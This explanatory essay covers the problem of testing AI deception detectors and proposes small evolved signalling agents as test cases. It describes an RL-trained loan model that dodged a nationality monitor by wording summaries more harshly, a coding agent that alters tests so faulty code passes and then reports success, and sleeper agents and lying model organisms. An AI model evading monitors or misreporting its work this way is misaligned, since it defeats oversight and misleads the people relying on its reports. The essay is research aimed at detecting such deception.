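# Small evolved agents as test cases for deception detectors

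## Why deception detectors lack reliable test cases

A deception detector is a method that predicts whether an AI system is deceiving someone. Some detectors judge a system by what it writes or does. Others examine the numbers it computes while producing an answer, because a system that can deceive its developers on purpose might also avoid showing any sign of deception in its behaviour. Developers could run a detector during safety tests or while the system is in use, and investigate whenever it flags deception.

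People need to know that a deception detector works before they rely on its alarms, and testing it requires examples that someone has correctly sorted into deceptive and honest. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025), Smith, Chughtai and Nanda of Google DeepMind argue that the field lacks such examples and that this is the main obstacle to the research. One possible response is to set large language models aside for a while and test detectors on artificial agents so small that a person can read every number in them.

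### Basic concepts

A neural network is a mathematical function made of many simple units joined by weighted connections. Each unit multiplies its inputs by the weights of their connections, adds the results and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a fixed curve *f*. For inputs *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, the unit's activation is *a* = *f*(*w*₁*x*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ + *b*). The weights stay fixed after training, while the activations change with every input. A large language model, the kind of network behind a chatbot, has billions of weights. Its single units often respond to several unrelated things at once, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on network internals by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026). This is one reason nobody can simply read off what such a model is doing.

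Neuroevolution and reinforcement learning are two ways to find good weights for a neural network. *Neuroevolution in Games* (Risi and Togelius, 2014) defines neuroevolution as generating neural networks with evolutionary algorithms. An experimenter starts with a population of random networks and scores each on a task. The better ones become parents of the next generation, with random changes and sometimes a mix of two parents' weights, and the cycle repeats many times. Reinforcement learning usually works on a single network. The network acts and receives a numerical reward, and an algorithm adjusts the weights so that actions followed by high reward become more likely. In both cases, the experimenter specifies the score that training increases.

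A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a label from a network's activations. Researchers record the activations while the network handles cases already labelled honest or deceptive, then fit a weighted sum of them that is high for the deceptive cases and low for the honest ones. If the probe also succeeds on new cases, the activations contain information that correlates with the label. But Barez and colleagues warn that the network may never use this information, and that the probe may have picked up another feature that happens to accompany the label.

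Ground truth is the correct answer, established independently of the method being tested. For example, a hospital evaluating a new tumour scan compares its results with biopsies.

The usual measure of a detector against ground truth is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen deceptive case a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing yields 0.5 and perfect separation yields 1. Suppose a detector gives three deceptive cases the scores 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two honest cases 0.5 and 0.2. It correctly ranks five of the six pairs of one deceptive and one honest case, missing only 0.4 against 0.5, so its AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

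Published figures are often far better than this. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) lists AUROCs above 0.99 for probes on "sleeper agents", language models with a trained-in trigger for bad behaviour, and between 0.96 and 0.999 for probes on strategic deception in a model with 70 billion weights. But wrong labels can distort an AUROC. If a test has 100 cases marked deceptive and 20 of them are mislabelled, a perfect detector ranks the 80 real cases above every honest one and treats the other 20 like honest cases, so it scores 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. A cruder detector that reacts to a surface feature found in all 100 cases and in none of the honest ones scores 1.0.

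### Reflexes, roles and changed beliefs

Smith and colleagues focus on strategic deception, in which a system tries to give someone a false belief to achieve some goal. Labelling a case as strategic therefore requires a claim about what the system believes and what its goal is. They describe three ways that claim can go wrong.

A misleading output may be a reflex. Smith and colleagues give the example of a language model that another team trained by reinforcement learning to assess loan applications. The model writes a summary of each application, and a second copy of the model decides on the loan from the summary. The training data rewarded favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any summary that mentioned nationality openly. The trained model began describing applicants from disfavoured countries more critically, which got past the monitor and still influenced the decision.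 The model may plan this concealment afresh each time, or it may only have acquired a habit of harsher wording for some nationalities, without representing the monitor internally. Smith and colleagues think the habit is more likely because the training was so narrow, but it is impossible to tell from the summaries alone.

The same doubt applies to the sleeper agents. Anthropic researchers attributed their probes' success to how clearly the model's activations show whether a prompt will trigger the bad behaviour. A probe could score very well by detecting that signal, whether or not the model had anything worth calling deceptive intent.

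Role-play also makes it hard to tell whether a model is deceiving. Researchers have trouble getting well-behaved chatbots to deceive, so they often put the chatbots in a story that calls for it. One prompt in MASK, a widely used honesty benchmark, casts the model as a secret service agent guarding classified material under the White House after a security incident. The President arrives and asks whether everything is secure. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro replied that it was, which MASK counts as dishonest. But it also described its own rigid posture and the adrenaline in its veins, so the reply looks much like an author writing a liar's dialogue, which deceives nobody. Smith and colleagues asked several Google models whether they would expect to meet such prompts in real use. All but one rated most parts of MASK much less plausible than a set of prompts from real applications. Smith and colleagues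 concede that the question itself draws attention to realism, so the ratings do not show that a model regards the scene as fiction while answering.

Finally, a prompt can change what a model believes, so that it honestly reports something false. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company. They then found it very hard to talk Gemini out of the new identity without strong evidence or prompts that resembled jailbreaks. When they wrote "Pretend you are Qwen" instead, a simple request to stop role-playing brought the old identity back. They take this difference as a sign that the plain instruction changed Gemini's belief, though they allow that other models may differ. If they are right about Gemini, a researcher who knows that it normally gives its real name might mislabel the honest answer "I am Qwen" as a lie.

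All three stem from a general difficulty in inferring mental states from behaviour. Beliefs, desires and actions are related, so an observer who knows two of them can make a fair guess at the third. Someone watching an animal sees its actions, can assume that it wants food, safety or a mate, and can infer its beliefs from these. With a language model, both the beliefs and the desires are in doubt. Plain conversation also offers little to observe except more statements, and when two of these conflict, nothing marks either as sincere.

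### Five workarounds

Smith and colleagues go through five ways around the problem. They consider all of them worth pursuing and none of them enough.

The most obvious workaround is to target known falsehoods instead of deception. These are cases where the model believes one thing and says the opposite, whatever its purpose, and they are easier to produce. Deceivers need to be able to say false things knowingly, so a falsehood detector could also be used on the model's answers to follow-up questions. But the definition still depends on what the model believes, which can be hard to determine. A model trained to answer wrongly after a trigger may "know" the right answer, or training may have taught it that the trigger changes which answer is right. It is also unclear whether a line of fiction counts as a falsehood. Even when a reply contains clear falsehoods, the label can miss them. In one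 MASK scenario, a church's assistant admitted to a visitor that there were rodents in the building but made up reassuring details, including a pest control firm. MASK labeled the reply honest because it checks each reply against a single proposition, in this case whether the staff knew of the rodents.

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and when that text states a plan to deceive, there is little doubt that the answer should be labeled deceptive. But a benchmark that takes its labels from written reasoning will label deception as honest whenever the model didn't write down its plan. It also can't be used to distinguish a detector of deception from a detector of sentences about deceiving. Later models might plan without writing anything down, write in code, or reason in internal states instead of words. A detector that examines a model's internal states would be most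 useful in those cases.

A third approach is to create a deceptive model deliberately. Researchers fine-tune a finished language model, which means training it further on selected examples, until it has a known flaw. They call the result a model organism. Smith and colleagues began their project hopeful about this approach and ended it less so. Training a model to lie changes what it says, but may produce only a reflex. Training it on invented documents can implant a belief, but this sometimes fails, especially if the belief is implausible, and checking whether it worked is the same problem as checking any other belief. Training the model to hide its lies makes checking harder, because it no longer reveals the belief when asked. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) argue in *Did you lie?* that the problem is circular, because proving that a model organism is lying requires showing that it believes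 otherwise, which is already a form of lie detection. Researchers can therefore build only model organisms whose lies are detectable in some way.

Researchers can also look for deception that nobody arranged, such as a software agent that alters a test so that its faulty code passes and then reports success. Smith and colleagues favor this approach because an agent's actions can contradict what it says. But behavior in real situations has more innocent explanations, including habit, and current models may not deceive strategically in them at all. Two benchmarks from October 2026 also study agents that act, but in arranged situations. *AgentDecept* (2026) has 477 task variants that put an agent under pressure, with matched controls that do not, and compares the agent's report with a log of what it saw and did. *DecepEval* (2026) pairs neutral and tempting versions of 1,532 tasks. Comparisons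 like these can establish that a report was false and that pressure made false reports more common, but a log is less useful for determining whether the agent intended to mislead anyone.

The last workaround is to hope that detectors trained on easy cases will also work on hard ones. Machine learning models have generalized this way before, and Smith and colleagues do not predict that detectors will fail to do so. They argue that nobody can find out without sure examples of strategic deception, and that a company is unlikely to halt a release because of a detector nobody has been able to check. The early evidence is mixed at best. *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026) reports a negative result.

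### More hopeful replies

Readers widely agreed with the paper about the pitfalls, but agreed less about how much they matter. In a public reply, a researcher who builds lie-detection benchmarks called such work slow and difficult but still tractable, mainly by using known falsehoods. The researcher argued that, for many factual statements, it is possible to measure whether a model believes them by rephrasing the question, changing the setting, and seeing whether the model relies on the statement in other tasks. On this view, if a model holds a stable belief and asserts the contrary, a detector has something definite to find, and nobody needs to settle what the model intended.

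This argument is convincing for facts like the capital of France, but less so for the cases that cause most concern. A model keeping up a lie in one setting will also lie to questioners in that setting, so they must infer its belief from how it behaves elsewhere. Cooney and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute nevertheless show that careful checking is possible. They trained 13 model organisms whose written reasoning reveals a belief that their answers deny, then tested whether the models also used that belief in tasks that required it but didn't mention it.

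Another reply questions the distinction between deceiving and playing a deceiver. A human actor has a real self to return to, but a language model learned to continue all kinds of text, and its helpful assistant persona may be just the character it adopts most readily. If so, it may be pointless to ask whether the model "really" deceived. It would be better to ask whether the behaviour stops when the stakes become real, though this is hard to test without real stakes.

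Smith and colleagues suggest a test that avoids labelling single statements. In a two-player game where better liars win more often, two equally good liars should each win half the time. If one player is then given a lie detector that works, that player's share of wins will rise above half. They warn that a detector could also help without detecting lies. In Werewolf, a party game in which a few hidden werewolves mislead the villagers, the werewolves do most of the lying, so a "lie detector" could succeed just by recognising who is a werewolf. Still, a game has written rules and a known prize, which conversation with a chatbot lacks.

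### Agents small enough to read

One proposal is to test deception detectors on very small agents. An experimenter simulates a world with a sender and a receiver. The sender can observe something the receiver cannot, such as where food lies, and can emit a signal, such as a light. The payoffs sometimes reward the sender when the receiver goes to the wrong place. Evolution or reinforcement learning then produces many senders, some of which may send misleading signals. The experimenter labels each signal by a fixed rule, based on the state of the world, the receiver's response and the payoffs to both, and works out from the weights how the sender's network produces the signal. After that, the experimenter gives a detector the network's activations without the labels and computes its AUROC.

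Small evolved agents are attractive test cases because many questions that are otherwise matters of opinion have definite answers. The simulator holds a complete record of what was true and what each agent sensed, and the payoffs are written in the program. The agent's network can also be small enough to test exhaustively. For example, a network with ten on/off sensors, five hidden units and two outputs has 60 connections and 7 biases. If it has no memory, its sensors can present it with only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different situations, and an ordinary laptop can run all of them in a moment. The experimenter then knows what the agent will do in every situation it could meet, and can remove a unit and run the cases again to see exactly what that unit contributed.

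Small evolved agents avoid two of the three labelling problems. They have no persona and read no prompts, so they cannot be role-playing, and no instruction can change their beliefs. Smith and colleagues recommend comparing a system's behaviour across slightly different situations, and these comparisons are also much easier to interpret with such agents. Changing a chatbot's prompt may have the effect the researcher intended, or it may instead alter the chatbot's beliefs or start a role-play. With an evolved agent, the researcher can change one sensor reading alone.

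The reflex problem remains, because the proposal does not guarantee agents with beliefs or intentions, and in a network of 60 weights a reflex is by far the most likely finding. Knowing the payoffs does not help, since they show what selection favoured but not whether the agent wants anything. Smith and colleagues similarly remark that one could call reproductive success the goal of every animal, although animals do not think about it. It would be safer to call these signals functionally deceptive, meaning that they benefit the sender by making the receiver act, to its own detriment, as if something false were true. Biologists apply the same kind of standard to animal signals, some of which belong to the lowest level of deception in the scheme that Smith and colleagues borrow from animal research.

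A low score on these agents may not mean that a detector is bad. Smith and colleagues expect simple deception to rely on one-off mechanisms with little in common, so a good detector of strategic deception might correctly flag none of these agents. The agents' small size is also a concern. In *Lessons from building a model organism testbed*, Clymer and colleagues tried two detectors on deceptive model organisms, which they built mostly from a language model with 70 billion weights. That model is about a billion times larger than the ten-sensor agent, yet Joshua Clymer, who led the project, concluded that the organisms were too toy-like for the results to carry over to the best models of the day.

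These objections don't rule out a more modest use for small evolved agents, which is checking what a probe responds to. A probe that scores well on a large model might be responding to the deception or to something that accompanies it, and usually nobody can tell which. In a network that someone fully understands, researchers can check whether the probe's score follows the part of the computation that makes the signal misleading or a sensor that happens to be on at the same time. If a detector confuses the two in a network of a dozen units, there is little reason to trust it in a larger one.

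### Whether anyone has built such a benchmark

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a complete benchmark of this kind, though its parts exist separately. *InterpBench* (2024) provides small transformers, the type of network used in language models, whose makers fixed their internal workings in advance so that others could test analysis methods on them, but these networks do not deceive. In *Among Us* (2025), Golechha and Garriga-Alonso tested probes on agents playing a game of hidden impostors and reported AUROCs above 0.95. However, the agents were large language models, and the ground truth came from a language model's ratings of their outputs.

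A hobbyist's project, prithvigg's *MindFlayer*, may come closest to what the proposal asks for. It rewarded a language model for misleading a panel of AI investigators, gave it no examples of deception to copy, and logged how the investigators' beliefs shifted in every round. This meets much of the proposal, since the incentive is explicit and the effect on the receivers is recorded. But the model has half a billion weights, too many for anyone to read one by one. *AgentDecept* and *DecepEval* also offer firm evidence about what agents did, but they too use language models.

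No one has yet carried out all three steps on a single set of agents: producing misleading signals with independent labels, fully explaining the network behind them, and scoring a detector on the same activations. The first step has the longest history, because researchers studying how animal communication evolves were breeding small signalling agents well before there were deception detectors to test.

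## Evolving agents that send misleading signals

Misleading signals can evolve when one agent gains from another's mistake and has some way to cause it. To study how communication begins, Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007), in *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*, created these conditions with simulated robots that looked for food and could emit blue light. The scoring rewarded only finding food and avoiding poison. Yet in one of the four breeding schemes, the robots evolved to light up away from the food, and other robots still tended to drive towards the light.

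### The arena, the robots and the score

The arena was a three-metre square with a food source near one corner and a poison source near the opposite one. Both glowed red, and the robots could see the glow from anywhere. The sources differed only in the disc of paper underneath, which was grey for food and black for poison. A robot had to drive onto the paper for its floor sensors to detect it.

Each robot had two tracks, a 360-degree camera and a ring that could light up blue for the other robots to see. Lighting up carried no penalty. The robot's controller was a neural network that turned sensor readings into movements and signals. Every 50 milliseconds it took in ten numbers. Two recorded recent contact with food and with poison, and the other eight gave the amount of red and of blue in each quarter of the camera image. Three outputs set the speeds of the two tracks and switched the blue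 light on or off. Every input connected directly to every output, so the network had 30 weights and no hidden units.

A robot gained a point for each 50-millisecond step it spent on the food and lost one for each step on the poison. A trial lasted 1,200 steps, or one minute, and each colony of ten robots went through ten trials from random starting positions. Only eight robots could fit around the food at once, and they sometimes pushed each other away. The robots' interests conflicted only because of this crowding, since a robot that drew others to the food risked losing its own place.

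Floreano and colleagues stored each weight as eight bits, so each robot's genome had 240 bits. Each lineage, or independent evolutionary run, began with random genomes for 100 colonies of ten robots. After each generation, the program picked 200 of the 1,000 robots as parents and paired them at random. It crossed the two genomes at a random point with a probability of 0.05, then mutated each bit with a probability of 0.01, or 2.4 bits per genome on average. Each lineage ran for 500 generations. Those half a million one-minute trials would have taken almost a year of non-stop running with physical robots, so the researchers used a physics simulator. At the end, they loaded evolved genomes into real robots, which behaved as the simulated ones had.

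### Four breeding schemes

The experiment varied how related the robots in a colony were and how parents were selected. Colonies had either ten clones or ten unrelated robots. The 200 parents were either the robots with the best individual scores or all the members of the 20 best colonies. Each of the four combinations had 20 lineages, and the researchers compared them with control lineages that evolved with their blue lights disabled.

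| | Best individuals become parents | Best colonies become parents |
|---|---|---|
| **Clones** | Informative signals; colonies do better than with lights disabled | Informative signals; colonies do better than with lights disabled |
| **Unrelated robots** | Light away from food, which most lineages still approach; colonies do worse than with lights disabled | Informative signals; colonies do better than with lights disabled |

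Among clones selected by colony, two honest signalling systems evolved. In 12 lineages, the robots lit up near the food and approached blue light. In the other eight, they lit up near the poison, and in seven of those eight they avoided blue light. *The Evolution of Communication in Robot Societies* (Mitri, 2009), the doctoral thesis of one of the researchers, reports that the lineages that marked food did better. They averaged 0.43 on a scale where 1 means spending the whole trial on food, while those that marked poison averaged 0.33. Still, none of the 20 lineages changed systems in the last 200 generations. A robot that changed its signal while the others kept their old response would have sent them the wrong way.

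Two of the other schemes also produced honest signals, for different reasons. When clones are selected by individual score, a robot that helps its neighbours still helps copies of its own genome. When unrelated robots are selected by colony, a robot gains from its neighbours' success. Robots signalled less consistently under these schemes. Those in poison-marking lineages lit up on poison 18% of the time in one scheme and 24% in the other, compared with 82% for clones selected by colony. A few of these less consistent lineages later switched to marking food.

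Unrelated robots selected individually had neither tie. In all 20 lineages they tended to light up far from the food. The other robots approached blue light in 17 of the 20 lineages, although one would expect them to learn to avoid it or at least ignore it. If approach and avoidance were equally likely, robots would approach the light in 17 or more of the 20 lineages in about one of every 800 experiments. Floreano and colleagues measured the response by placing a robot 50 centimetres from a stationary, lit one and checking after ten steps whether it had moved closer or further away.

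Mitri reports that the colonies also did 4.7% worse than control colonies that had no lights, whereas being able to signal raised performance by 7% to 17% in the other three schemes. The loss is small, but it means the signals in this scheme did harm rather than merely failing to help.

### How an accidental cue became misleading

Oddly, the robots approached a light that was more common away from food. Floreano and colleagues suspected that the attraction dated from an earlier stage, when the light did lead to food. Two years later, Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009) tested this in *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests* by evolving lineages in which each robot's light came on at random, half of the time, so the robots could not control it. As these robots got better at finding food and staying there, they gathered around it, and from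 the third generation on, blue light was more intense near the food than elsewhere. The light had become informative, and after the ninth generation the robots approached it.

The researchers measured this with an index based on Shannon entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty. At each step before a robot reached the food, they ranked the four quarters of its camera image from most to least blue, and noted which one contained the food. Let *p*₁ be the share of steps in which the food was in the bluest quarter, *p*₂ the share for the second bluest, and so on. The entropy is *H* = −(*p*₁ ln *p*₁ + … + *p*₄ ln *p*₄). It is highest when all four shares are 0.25, which gives *H*max = ln 4, or about 1.39. The information index is

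*I* = (*H*max − *H*) / *H*max

so *I* is 0 when blue light says nothing about where the food is and 1 when it always lies in the same predictable direction relative to the food. Modest values can still be useful to a robot. If the food were in the bluest quarter 52% of the time and in each of the others 16% of the time, *I* would be only 0.12, though a robot heading for the bluest quarter would be right twice as often as one choosing at random.

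When the robots' genomes did control the light, the first generations looked much like the random control. New robots lit up about half the time wherever they were, the successful ones gathered at the food, and *I* rose to its maximum of 0.12 at generation 16. But the light now attracted competitors, and robots that lit up less at the food kept their places more easily. *I* then fell steeply until generation 46. After generation 52, the robots were reliably less likely to light up near food than near poison, and nearly always less likely than in the rest of the arena. Discover's *Robots evolve to deceive one another* reported this as deceit, while Mitri writes that the robots concealed information and did not evolve to deceive. Which description fits depends on the definition of a deceptive signal.

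The information in the blue light never fell to zero. Mitri and colleagues attribute this to feedback between senders and receivers. When the light is informative, other robots move towards it, which greatly disadvantages a robot that lights up at the food. As the light becomes less informative, the others respond less, so lighting up does less harm and selection against it weakens before all the information is gone. The response did decline as this predicts, to an average of 0.06 on a scale from −1 to 1, compared with 0.2 in the random control. The direct evidence for the feedback is weaker, since the correlation between the robots' response and the strength of selection against lighting up at food averaged only 0.13 and was significant in 11 of the 20 lineages.

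Mutation could also maintain the information by constantly producing new robots that light up at the food. The researchers tested this by cutting the mutation and crossover rates a hundredfold from generation 250. (Robots that had low rates from the start never learned to forage well.) The robots then lit up near food 8% of the time instead of 12%, but neither the information nor the attraction changed. With fewer harmful mutations, more robots foraged successfully and stood at the food, which made up for their lighting up less often. Some of the information came from the robots' positions, because they had to be at the food to eat.

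Behavior varied widely in the final populations. Over the last ten generations, 61.5% of the robots never lit up near food, while 11.2% did so more than half the time. About a third avoided blue light, and another third approached it more than twice as strongly as the average. Mitri attributes the colonies' 4.7% loss to the 2.3% of robots with the most extreme responses, which scored 0.01 on average, against 0.29 for robots with the best response. With those scores, the extreme group would lower the average by only about 2%, so it probably explains around half of the loss.

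This mixture is useful for testing detectors because the same population produces misleading, silent and informative robots whose networks have the same shape. A robot from the "misleading" scheme may not mislead, so experimenters have to check each one.

### Creating a conflict without losing the receivers

To get misleading signals, an experimenter has to design the task so that honest signals reduce the sender's fitness. The experimenter can easily remove this conflict of interest between sender and receivers by accident, for example by leaving enough room around the food for every agent, or by giving every agent in a group the same genome to save computing time. Either change would push evolution towards honest signals. The experimenter would notice that the signals predicted where the food was and that groups did better with them than without them.

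Experimenters can also vary the strength of the conflict by degrees. Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2010), in *Relatedness influences signal reliability in evolving robots*, bred groups of eight robots at five levels of relatedness, with 30 lineages at each. They defined relatedness as the chance that a robot seeing a signal is a clone of the sender. Signals became more reliable as relatedness rose, with a correlation of 0.58. At relatedness 0, the robots' light signals were less reliable, and their foraging was worse, than in control lineages that were blind to blue light. *Conflict of interest and signal interference lead to the breakdown* similarly reports a selection experiment on living bacteria in which lower relatedness weakened a chemical signalling system that the bacteria use to coordinate.

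Whether signals are honest or unreliable depends on where the agents signal and what receivers can infer from it, so counting signals is a poor way to tell which kind has evolved. In the 2010 experiment, how often the robots lit up had no significant correlation with relatedness, and honest lineages lit up about as often as unreliable ones. Among clones, lineages that lit up more foraged much better (a correlation of 0.88), but among unrelated robots they foraged worse (−0.49).

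Too much conflict causes the opposite problem, because receivers with nothing to gain from a signal evolve to ignore it. Krakauer and Johnstone (1995), in *The evolution of exploitation and honesty in animal communication*, had already seen this in simulations where both senders and receivers were small neural networks. When producing a signal reduced the sender's fitness, honesty and exploitation coexisted. Receivers got some honest information, but their networks also had accidental preferences that senders could briefly exploit. Receivers evolved to lose each exploited preference, while selection and random drift kept producing new ones. When signalling did not reduce fitness, nothing maintained honesty, and receivers quickly stopped responding, which left senders with less to exploit.

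Critics doubted that such simple networks reveal much about animals. *An exaggerated preference for simple neural network models of signal evolution?* argues that they may not respond to exaggerated signals as real recognition systems do. This objection is serious for biologists, but it matters less for testing detectors, because there the small networks are themselves under study and don't need to represent real animals.

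It is harder to explain why the Lausanne robots kept responding, since emitting light carried no direct penalty for them either. The random-light control suggests that they did so because feeding robots gathered in one place, so some light still came from around the food whatever the senders evolved to do. Theorists have also moved away from the idea that signals must carry a penalty to stay honest. *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs* (2023) uses a mathematical model to show that honest signals can be stable when they carry no penalty or even benefit the sender, depending on the trade-offs that senders face. Experimenters therefore have options besides penalizing signals. They can leave a cue that senders cannot fully suppress, or let sender and receiver share an interest in some trials but not in others.

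If receivers have stopped responding, disabling the signals will not change how well they forage, and a receiver placed near a signalling agent will be as likely to move away as to approach. The second test has to be applied to each receiver individually, because opposite responses can cancel out in an average. The average response in the final Lausanne populations was only 0.05, which could be mistaken for indifference, but many robots approached strongly and many others fled.

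Sometimes no signals evolve, possibly because of the layout of the world. In *Conditions Enabling the Evolution*, Reggia found that food signals were most likely to evolve when food was hard to locate but plentiful once found. Choosing parents from the same neighbourhood and placing offspring nearby also helped. An experimenter who sees no signals might therefore change the food supply before changing the conflict.

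### Lineages, controls and saved ancestors

Because evolution depends on chance, a single run can misrepresent what a set-up produces. Wischmann, Floreano and Keller (2012), in *Historical contingency affects signaling strategies and competitive abilities in evolving populations*, started 20 populations of cooperating robots under identical conditions, with two colours of light available. Eleven populations evolved one signal, which marked the food. The other nine added a second signal that meant there was no food nearby. The two groups began to diverge within ten generations and never converged, though the single signal was more efficient.

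Detecting rare outcomes takes even more runs. *To Cooperate or Not to Cooperate* simulated agents that could hunt small prey alone or large prey together. When each agent had a clone for a partner and the population began by hunting small prey, full cooperation evolved in only 4 of 30 runs. If that is the true rate, an experimenter has about an even chance of never seeing the outcome with five lineages, and about a 6% chance with 20. With too few lineages, the results change when someone repeats the experiment with new random numbers. Adding more robots from the same lineages does not solve this. The histograms of the final Lausanne populations cover 200,000 robots, but these descend from 20 independent starts, and robots from the same start share much of what they inherited.

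Controls have to separate the effect of the signals from everything else that affects foraging, and the robot experiments used several kinds. Lineages that evolve with their lights disabled show whether being able to signal helps or harms a population in the long run. They could not explain the attraction to blue light, because with the lights off there is nothing to approach. The random-light control helped explain it by measuring how much information came from the robots' positions alone. Without that control, a researcher might conclude that the senders were signalling honestly when they were only standing at the food. Using receivers that cannot see the signal serves a similar purpose, because selection then does not act on when senders use it.

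Wischmann and colleagues also blocked signals in robots that had already evolved to use them, testing each colour separately, on the food and away from it, in each of 1,000 generations. In the two-signal populations, blocking the "no food here" light lowered performance from the second generation onwards, while the same change never had a significant effect in the one-signal populations. Blocking tests what a particular signal does for these robots now, while comparing them with a lineage that evolved without lights answers a broader question. Blocking is more useful for studying a misleading signal, because robots that evolve without lights may also develop other ways of foraging, which could cause a difference in performance.

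The blocking experiment was possible only because the researchers could go back to every generation. Saving ancestors matters at least as much when signals become misleading, because the most informative period may be brief. In the 2009 experiment it peaked at generation 16 of 500. Someone who kept only the last generation would have found silent robots weakly attracted to blue light, with no way to tell where the attraction came from. Saved ancestors can also provide useful comparisons for a misleading agent, since they have the same sensors and network layout. At 264 bits per genome, the size used in 2009, all 500 generations of a lineage take up only about 17 megabytes.

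The genomes are of little use without an exact record of the program that produced them. Winfield (2024), in *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology*, proposes that reports of such experiments state the population size, the number of generations, how genes map to the robot, what the score rewards and how selection works. His list leaves out the rates of mutation and crossover, and accounts of the Lausanne work disagree on both. The 2007 paper describes ten inputs, 30 weights and a crossover probability of 0.05. Mitri reports the same results in her thesis but gives 11 inputs (the extra one is a constant), 33 weights and a crossover probability of 0.2. For the run with reduced mutation, the thesis gives rates ten times lower than those in the 2009 paper. These differences are probably slips or changes between versions and hardly affect the biological conclusions,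 but anyone explaining one of these robots weight by weight needs to know whether it had 30 weights or 33.

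## Training agents to bluff or mislead by reinforcement learning

The Lausanne robots kept the same weights all their lives, so a lineage could improve only from one generation to the next. Reinforcement learning changes an agent's weights while it acts, so the agent can learn within a single training run that a certain signal increases its reward. Designers often give these agents memory by feeding some of the network's activations back into it at the next step. An agent with memory can treat a player who has just called its bluff differently from one who has not, even after training ends and its weights stop changing. Evolved networks can also have memory, although the Lausanne robots had almost none.

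### Signalling games

In a simple signaling game, a sender sees whether the world is in state A or B, each equally likely, and signals to a receiver, who must choose the matching action. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) uses this game to show that communication can fail even between players who want the same thing. If the receiver ignores the signals, both players earn 0.5 on average, and neither can do better by changing strategy alone.

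A conflict of interest limits communication further. In a standard model by the economists Crawford and Sobel, the state is a number between 0 and 1. The receiver wants to match it, the sender wants an action higher by a bias *b*, and signals do not directly affect either player's payoff. At equilibrium, where neither player gains by changing strategy alone, the sender can reveal only which of *N* intervals contains the state. The largest possible *N* is the largest whole number for which 2*bN*(*N* − 1) < 1. A bias of 0.02 allows five intervals, a bias of 0.1 allows two, and a bias of 0.25 or more leaves one, which tells the receiver nothing. The receiver interprets these vague messages correctly, so it is not deceived. *The Algorithmic Advantage* (2026) adds that reinforcement learning never produces a stable language when the two players' preferences differ. Misleading signals in such games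 may therefore be short-lived, so saving earlier versions of the agents matters here too.

In *Maynard Smith revisited*, Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2025) trained agents on the Sir Philip Sidney game, which the biologist John Maynard Smith devised to explain honest begging. A Beneficiary, who may be thirsty, can signal at a cost *c*. A Donor then either keeps its water and is sure to survive, or gives it away and survives with probability *U*. A Beneficiary that gets the water is sure to survive. Without it, a thirsty Beneficiary dies and one that is not thirsty survives with probability *V*. Each player's reward is its own chance of survival plus *r* times the other's, where *r* is their relatedness. Maynard Smith predicted that, for suitable values of *c*, *U*, *V* and *r*, only thirsty Beneficiaries would signal and Donors would give water only in response to a signal.

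The agents used Q-learning, which keeps a table estimating the value *Q* of each action *a* in each state *s*. After every round, an agent updates the entry for the action it took:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) ← *Q*(*s*, *a*) + α[*R* + γ max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)]

Here *R* is the reward, *s*′ is the next state, α sets the speed of learning and γ sets the weight of future rewards. The state was what both players had done in the previous round. The Beneficiary had three actions (no signal, a weak one or a strong one) and the Donor had two, which gave six states, so the Beneficiary's table held 18 numbers and the Donor's held 12. Each pair played 500 rounds, the first 50 at random, and the researchers ran 1,000 pairs for each set of values.

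Beneficiaries most often learned to stay silent. In the first setting, 83.3% of Beneficiaries learned never to signal, and 97.1% of Donors learned always to keep the water. In the second, 94.6% of Donors learned to give the water without being asked, though only 46.1% of Beneficiaries learned to stay silent. In the third, 82.4% of Beneficiaries stayed silent, while 48.2% of Donors always gave the water and 38.5% alternated between giving and keeping it.

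The chosen values largely explain this. A Donor gains by giving to a thirsty partner if *r* > 1 − *U*, and to one that is not thirsty if *r* > (1 − *U*)/(1 − *V*). In the first setting *r* was 0.5, below both thresholds (0.8 and 1). In the other two settings it was above both. The Donor's best action was therefore the same whether or not its partner was thirsty, so it had no use for a signal. Each Beneficiary was also either always thirsty or never thirsty, so it had no changing condition to report. The study shows that learners can settle on an outcome Maynard Smith did not predict, but it doesn't show that they would abandon honest signals where these help.

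To produce false begging, an experimenter can choose an *r* between the two thresholds, vary the thirst from round to round and let the Beneficiary sense it. With *U* = *V* = 0.5 and *r* = 0.6, a Donor does best to help only thirsty partners. If the Donor gives whenever it sees a signal, a Beneficiary that is not thirsty earns 1.3 − *c* by signalling and 1.1 by staying silent. False begging therefore benefits the Beneficiary if the signal cost *c* is less than 0.2, and the Donor loses by responding to it.

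### Bluffing games

A poker player facing a bet must match it or give up the pot, so they cannot ignore it as they could a free signal. This keeps bluffing worthwhile even though the players' interests are completely opposed.

Kuhn poker, one of the smallest games that involve bluffing, has three cards and two actions. Each player puts in one chip and receives a jack, a queen or a king. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) counts six information states for the first player, which are the different combinations of what that player can know when it has to act. Suppose the first player holds the queen and checks, and the second bets one chip. Calling costs one chip and can win the three in the pot, so it breaks even if one bet in four is a bluff. Since the second player always bets with a king, it should bet with a jack a third of the time, because ⅓ ÷ (1 + ⅓) = ¼. If it bluffs less, the first player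 can safely fold the queen, and if it bluffs more, calling becomes profitable. An experimenter can therefore work out how often a good agent should bluff before any training begins.

In Liar's Dice, a larger game, each player secretly rolls a die, and the players take turns making higher claims about all the dice until someone challenges the last claim. *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) gives 1,024 information states for four-sided dice and 24,576 for six-sided ones, so a computer can still check every state.

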